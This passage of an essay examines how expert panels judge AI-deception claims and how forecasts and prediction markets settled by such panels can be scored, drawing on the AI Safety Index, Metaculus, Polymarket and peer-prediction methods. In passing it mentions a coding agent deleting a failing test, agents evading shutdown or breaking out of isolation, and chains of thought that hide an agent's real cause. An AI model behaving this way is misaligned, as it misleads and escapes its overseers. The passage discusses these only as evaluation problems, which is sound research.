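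Neither correction is reliable, because the judges may have become more lenient about only one kind of conduct. If they now excuse misleading omissions, and the organisers chose many borderline cases of this kind as anchors, the anchors exaggerate how much the judging of ordinary transcripts has drifted. A better test is to have the year 2 panel re-judge a random sample of ordinary transcripts from year 1, mixed in with the new ones and not labelled by year.

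| Share of year 1 transcripts the year 2 panel calls deceptive | What happened to the models |
|---|---|
| 30% | They improved by the full ten points, and the anchor cases were unrepresentative |
| 25% | They improved by five points, and the rest was drift |
| 20% | They did not improve |
| 15% | They became worse, and drift hid it |

With 400 transcripts from each year, the margin of error on the difference between years is about five or six points. That sample is large enough to distinguish a ten-point improvement from none, but too small to detect a three-point improvement.

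The anchor cases are still useful for finding the cause. Suppose the panel's rate is the average of nine members' rates, and six of them also served in year 1. If those six still call 40% of the anchor cases deceptive and the three new members call only 10% deceptive, the average is 30%, and the change in membership explains the whole fall. If the six members' rate has fallen too, the organisers can have them judge some of the cases under the old rubric. A return to 40% would suggest that the revised rubric caused the fall. If the rate stays at 30%, either the judges have become laxer or "deceptive" has changed its meaning for them. The organisers could distinguish between these by asking a fresh group of outside experts to label the anchor cases each year. If the outsiders' rate has also fallen, the word's meaning has probably changed across the field.

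### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the closest existing thing to a regular panel verdict on AI safety, though it grades companies rather than models. The first edition appeared in 2024, and three more followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on each company, and outside experts grade the company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the average of the six grades, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The 2024 grades in the table come from United Nations University's *AI safety alert tech giants fail crucial safety test*.

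| Edition | Indicators | Graders | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | 33 | 6 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | 37 | 7 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. That description fits the most recent revision, which kept all 35 indicators and added one on safety incidents and one on military use, but it fits earlier revisions less well. Between the two 2025 editions, for example, the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks.

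Only four people, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, have served on every panel. In July 2026, two of the previous eight graders left and one joined. Graders choose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them grade every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which protects the graders' candour but prevents outsiders from recalculating how grades changed between two panels using only the graders who served on both.

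The changes in scores are hard to interpret. Among the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.64. Among the eight in both the December 2025 edition and the latest one, it fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta's score rose. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47. Companies may have improved and then slipped. In the latest edition, graders criticised several for weakening their promises to pause development, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, though it had in December. But the same pattern could have appeared if the panel had graded more generously in December 2025.

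The new indicators probably don't explain xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65. Both belong to the "current harms" area, where xAI already had an F in December. A change in expectations is harder to rule out. The 2026 graders also received a summary of new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a reference point. The institute told them that it set no thresholds for grades, but a published safety framework may look less impressive once the law requires one.

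Small changes in the overall grade mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in the 2026 scorecard because its score fell by 0.03 points, and the text of the same report still lists it as a C+. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, even though its grades rose in four of the six areas and fell in the other two.

Comparisons within one edition are safer, because the same panel grades all the companies on evidence from the same period. Anthropic has come first every time, and the top three companies have led the rest by at least half a point in each of the last three editions. To compare editions, the institute could ask its next panel to regrade a few of the December 2025 evidence files along with the new ones. It has kept the files, so this would mainly take the graders' time, though they could tell from the model names which files were old. If the new panel gave DeepSeek's December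 file about 0.5 instead of 1.02, most of DeepSeek's apparent decline would have come from the change in grading.

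## Using panel verdicts to settle forecasts and markets

A stable standard also matters to people who forecast a panel's verdict years in advance. Such forecasts would help a funder who has to choose between research programmes in 2027 and can't wait for a ruling in 2030. Forecasters still need somebody to rule eventually, because otherwise nobody can score or pay them.

### Paying out on a vague question

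In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance will buy at 40 cents, because each share is worth 60 cents to her on average. Trades like hers push the price towards the traders' combined estimate. Forecasting tournaments usually score each person's probability instead. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes.

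Vague claims are a poor fit for both forecasts and markets. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) mentions a colleague who knew of at least five operationalisations of "human-level AGI". Question writers can put a lot of work into a precise definition or accept that forecasters will be predicting slightly different things. If a panel promises to rule on the outcome, the writer can leave the hard cases to the judges.

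*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, relies on judges' verdicts to settle some of its questions. One question is whether people will successfully predict, using only interpretability, that a large AI model will misbehave. The list deliberately leaves "interpretability method" loosely defined and lets a "resolution council" interpret it. Another template has a blank for any research agenda, and forecasters estimate the chance that a named judge will, in hindsight, consider it worth a $10 million investment in 2023, which is close to what a funder of sparse autoencoder research wants to know.

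According to the list, a council might know no more than the forecasters about how much extinction risk comes from the first training run of a given size. A ruling is worth waiting for only if the judges will have better evidence by the time they rule, such as new experiments or access to a developer's records.

The rules must also cover a verdict of "cannot be decided". Metaculus, a forecasting platform, resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Forecasters get no score in either case, which can distort their answers. Suppose a panel has a 20% chance of finding a model deceptive, a 10% chance of clearing it and a 70% chance of being unable to decide. Only the first two outcomes are scored, so the best forecast is 20 / 30, or 67%, even though the panel will probably not find the model deceptive. Metaculus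 warns about questions that can realistically only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. Questions about deception could easily have this problem, because a fair "no" requires a test that would probably have caught any deception. A better question would ask for the probability of each of the three verdicts.

### Predicting the judges as well as the world

When a panel's verdict will settle a question, forecasters have to consider what will happen, who will be on the panel, how strict its members will be and how they will interpret the key word.

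For example, a Metaculus question opened in January 2025 on what percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. An early forecast combining 25 people's predictions had a median of about 30%, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 18% and the same chance that it would be above 50%.

This does not mean that forecasters saw a 30% chance that alignment techniques would be sufficient, because the forecast also includes a guess about how often experts are wrong about the techniques. The table shows several beliefs that lead to an expected share of 30%.

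| Experts who would say "sufficient" if the techniques were sufficient | Experts who would say so if they were not | Chance that the techniques are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 8% |
| 70% | 15% | 27% |
| 40% | 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 30% | Could be anything |

In the last row, the forecaster thinks that experts' opinions have nothing to do with whether the techniques work. She could predict the panel's verdict very accurately, and a developer would still learn nothing about safety from her forecast.

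The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute confused the two quantities in a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 AI experts. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that time as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

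Readers on an online forum objected in November 2025 that an expert's forecast of the panel's vote share can differ from her own probability of the outcome. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above her own probability. That is her best answer under squared error, which LEAP used, but under absolute error her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is more likely.

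The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This fixed only the description of the data. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one experienced forecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of estimating the share of panellists who would choose that scenario.

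The institute had two reasons for the original wording. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The wording also makes a stubborn expert separate his own opinion from what his colleagues will say. The institute added that one question out of 18 hardly affected its main findings, which seems fair. But the critics' proposal would have kept these advantages, because it asked for each expert's own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for a prediction of the panel's answer. Only the prediction can be scored, but readers mostly want the expert's own probability, so a tournament on an alignment panel's verdicts should ask for both.

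### What became of resolution councils

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council of 2019 seems to have stopped operating without issuing a well-known ruling. Its organisers launched it as a trial. Four years later, the Open Philanthropy list still had to include a sketch of its own council. Sempere writes that forecasting projects often end when the person who started them moves on. That may have happened here, although he doesn't mention the council. Losing its organiser is a particular danger for an alignment panel, because a question opened in 2027 may need judges in 2035.

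Metaculus now has Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the platform. A council may be one person or a group, and Metaculus can choose a replacement if a member is unavailable. Being able to replace members makes a ruling more likely, but forecasters may get a judge they hadn't expected. Long-running questions should therefore specify how replacements will be chosen and which version of the rubric applies.

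Most questions get far less attention. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells question writers that the platform rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. Its *Question Checklist* also tells writers to consider whether they are forecasting what a particular source will report more than the "true answer", and to list fallback sources if they want the true answer. For a claim like "this model is deceptive", the fallback might be a second panel, since no better source exists.

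### A disagreement that depended on METR

Forecasters can also use a future finding to work out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The median worried participant initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts.

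The two sides also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. Worried participants would worry less if years passed without one.

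Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. That is an average over the possible answers, so a particular answer could change minds much more. But most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, which no verdict on current models can settle.

To forecast the crux, participants must also predict what METR will be able to find and publish. A "no" could mean that the capabilities don't exist, that METR lacked the access to find them, or that a developer kept the finding out of the published text. Forecasters could also disagree about whether METR's 2026 report on agents that broke out of their isolation already counts. A "no" would have told participants more if the question had required METR to test for these capabilities with adequate access.

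### When anonymous token holders rule

Polymarket, the largest prediction market, has shown what can go wrong when the judges have money at stake. According to cryptonewz (2025), in March 2025 anyone could propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone else could challenge it. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA then voted on disputes, and more tokens gave a holder more votes.

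That month, a $7 million Polymarket market took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal. It resolved to "yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large token holder had cast many of the "yes" votes. Polymarket admitted that the ruling was unexpected and too early, but it let the result stand, gave no refunds and promised clearer rules.

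A much larger dispute followed in July, over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. He had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Many news outlets called the outfit a suit, but the token holders ruled that it wasn't one. DL News quotes the argument that an earlier market on his clothing had resolved to "No" and that nothing had changed. That precedent gave voters a reason not to look at the new evidence.

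The voters' incentives were poor in two ways. UMA rewards people for voting with the majority (cryptonewz, 2025), so a voter who is sure that the jacket is a suit should still vote "no" if she expects most others to. Voters could also bet on the markets they were judging. The risk that a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens should, in theory, discourage cheating, but The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts the value of all UMA tokens at $95 million, compared with $242 million of trading in the suit market alone. The trading figure overstates the money at risk, since people can trade the same share many times. Still, the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, so a few people could have had a lot to gain from a wrong ruling and little to lose.

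In August 2025, UMA limited outcome proposals on Polymarket to an approved list of proposers. This should reduce careless proposals, but token holders still decide disputes, which have continued. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $345 million market stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement with Iran might not have met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. In July, two traders sued Polymarket over a market about bitcoin sales by the company Strategy. *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, 2026) reports that the market resolved to "no", although the traders say Strategy had disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing.

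After the suit ruling, one prominent bettor suggested that Polymarket should decide disputes itself. Its American rival Kalshi already works roughly like this, and its staff have had trouble with vague words too. In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the Super Bowl halftime show, and traders disagreed about whether she had "performed". Kalshi found the answer too unclear and paid both sides according to the last price before the event. Polymarket's version of the market resolved to "yes". Kalshi's staff don't gain from one answer over the other the way a token holder with a bet can, but their company wants to avoid angry customers and lawsuits, and splitting the money is an easy way to do that.

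An expert panel on alignment would be better placed than either. Its members would have public names, receive the same fee however they voted, publish their reasons and hold no bets on the result. But nine known people are easier to bribe or threaten than thousands of anonymous ones, and five votes would decide a case. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a scenario in which Polymarket has 100 questions about AI with $1 million of liquidity each. If a panel's verdict settled such a market, somebody might find it worthwhile to influence the panel. A tournament with modest prizes would provide similar forecasts and give people much less reason to do so.

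Any market on a verdict should close before the panel shows its draft to anyone. If it stayed open while both sides checked the draft reasoning, a developer's employees could trade profitably on the draft for a week. The judges shouldn't see the price before they vote. A price of 90 cents could anchor them on "yes", and the traders would then help cause the outcome they were predicting.

### Fifty rulings for a thousand claims

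Forecasts can also reduce the number of claims a panel needs to judge. Suppose forecasters give probabilities for 1,000 claims, such as "the panel would find that this model misled its user in this transcript", but the panel has time to judge only 50. The organisers wait until the forecasts are final, draw 50 claims at random, and pay 20 times the usual reward on those and nothing on the rest. Each claim has a 5% chance of selection, so a forecast that would earn S if every claim were judged still earns 0.05 × 20S = S on average.

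If the panel judges only a random sample of claims, forecasters have the same reason to be careful and honest as if it judged them all, but only if they can't guess which claims the organisers will draw. If the panel tends to judge the interesting cases, forecasters will neglect the dull ones. The organisers could use numbers from a public lottery to pick the sample, so that everyone can check the draw.

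Judging only some of the claims makes the rewards more variable. Suppose a forecaster's rewards across 1,000 claims average $1, with a standard deviation of $1. She would get $1,000 for certain if the panel judged every claim. If it judged 50 chosen at random and each reward were multiplied by 20, she would still get $1,000 on average, but with a standard deviation of about $140. Some people will dislike the risk and give more cautious forecasts. The organisers should at least avoid negative rewards, since few people would accept a loss 20 times the usual size.

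Fifty rulings also give only a rough indication of who forecasts best. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score over all 1,000 claims is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference on individual claims has a standard deviation of 0.15. The better forecaster would have the better average score on the 50 judged claims only about five times in six.

The draw can favour more important claims. If 200 of the claims matter for a release decision, the organisers could give each of these a 15% chance of selection and the other 800 a 2.5% chance, which still means about 50 rulings. To keep the incentives the same, they would pay 6.7 times the usual reward on the important claims and 40 times on the others.

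The panel's rulings also show how far to trust the forecasts on the other 950 claims. If the panel agrees with only 12 of 20 claims that forecasters had put at about 80%, the forecasts may be too high. But 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%, so the organisers should combine several rounds before correcting the forecasts. When a decision depends on one claim, the panel should judge that claim directly, whatever the forecast.

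*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a related attempt to scale up generalist research, which involves judging claims across many fields without specialist knowledge. Judgments of alignment claims are probably harder to scale, because forecasters would need to see enough of the case file to make an informed guess. Giving 1,000 transcripts to outside forecasters may be impossible if a developer considers them confidential.

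### Scoring forecasts without a ruling

Some questions will never get a ruling, or will get one too late to be useful. When the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the accuracy of forecasts from its large tournament on existential risk in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it had known outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions. Researchers have devised several ways to reward forecasters by comparing their answers with one another's.

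Dražen Prelec, a psychologist, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of experts call the coding agent that deleted a failing test deceptive, but people had predicted 25%. Everyone who said "deceptive" earns ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47. If the rest had a predicted share of 75% and an actual share of 60%, they earn −0.22. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

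The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the agent deceptive will expect more people to share that view than someone who disagrees will. She therefore expects her view to turn out more common than the average prediction, so she should answer honestly. The proof assumes many respondents who start from similar beliefs, so the method suits a large survey better than a panel of nine.

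Bayesian truth serum gives a higher score to answers that are more common than the panel predicted. This rewards experts for reporting what they believe, even if they are wrong. If a chain of thought hides the real cause of an agent's behaviour and misleads every expert, nobody gives the correct answer, so it can't be more common than predicted.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Since the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best strategy is usually to assume that the other group is trying to find the truth, and to do the same. In an experiment on questions with known answers, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

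But the method rewards shared error as much as shared knowledge. Two groups of sceptics like those in the 2023 project might both put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and two groups of worried experts might both say 20%. Both pairs would get nearly perfect scores, although their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 150. A forecaster with unusual evidence also has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other group doesn't have it. Mixing sceptics and worried experts in both groups would help with the first problem but not the second.

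A self-resolving market pays out according to its own later forecasts. In the version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, people forecast one after another and the process stops at a random point. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the estimate towards a late forecast, which is used in place of the true outcome. The late forecaster has seen all the previous forecasts and has some evidence of her own, so she should know more than anyone before her. But if earlier forecasters expect her to believe a misleading chain of thought, they will earn more by predicting her mistake than by correcting it.

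Occasional rulings would weaken this incentive. If the panel judges a random 5% of the claims and the organisers pay 20 times the usual reward on those, a forecaster who recognises that the chain of thought is misleading can expect to profit, provided the panel has logs or replays that reveal the real cause. If the judges have read only the same chain of thought, she will lose money despite being right. The organisers can guard against that by including planted-truth cases among the claims and paying according to what the researchers trained the model to do, provided they have checked that the training worked. They could also use these cases to measure how often the forecasters and the panel make the same mistakes.
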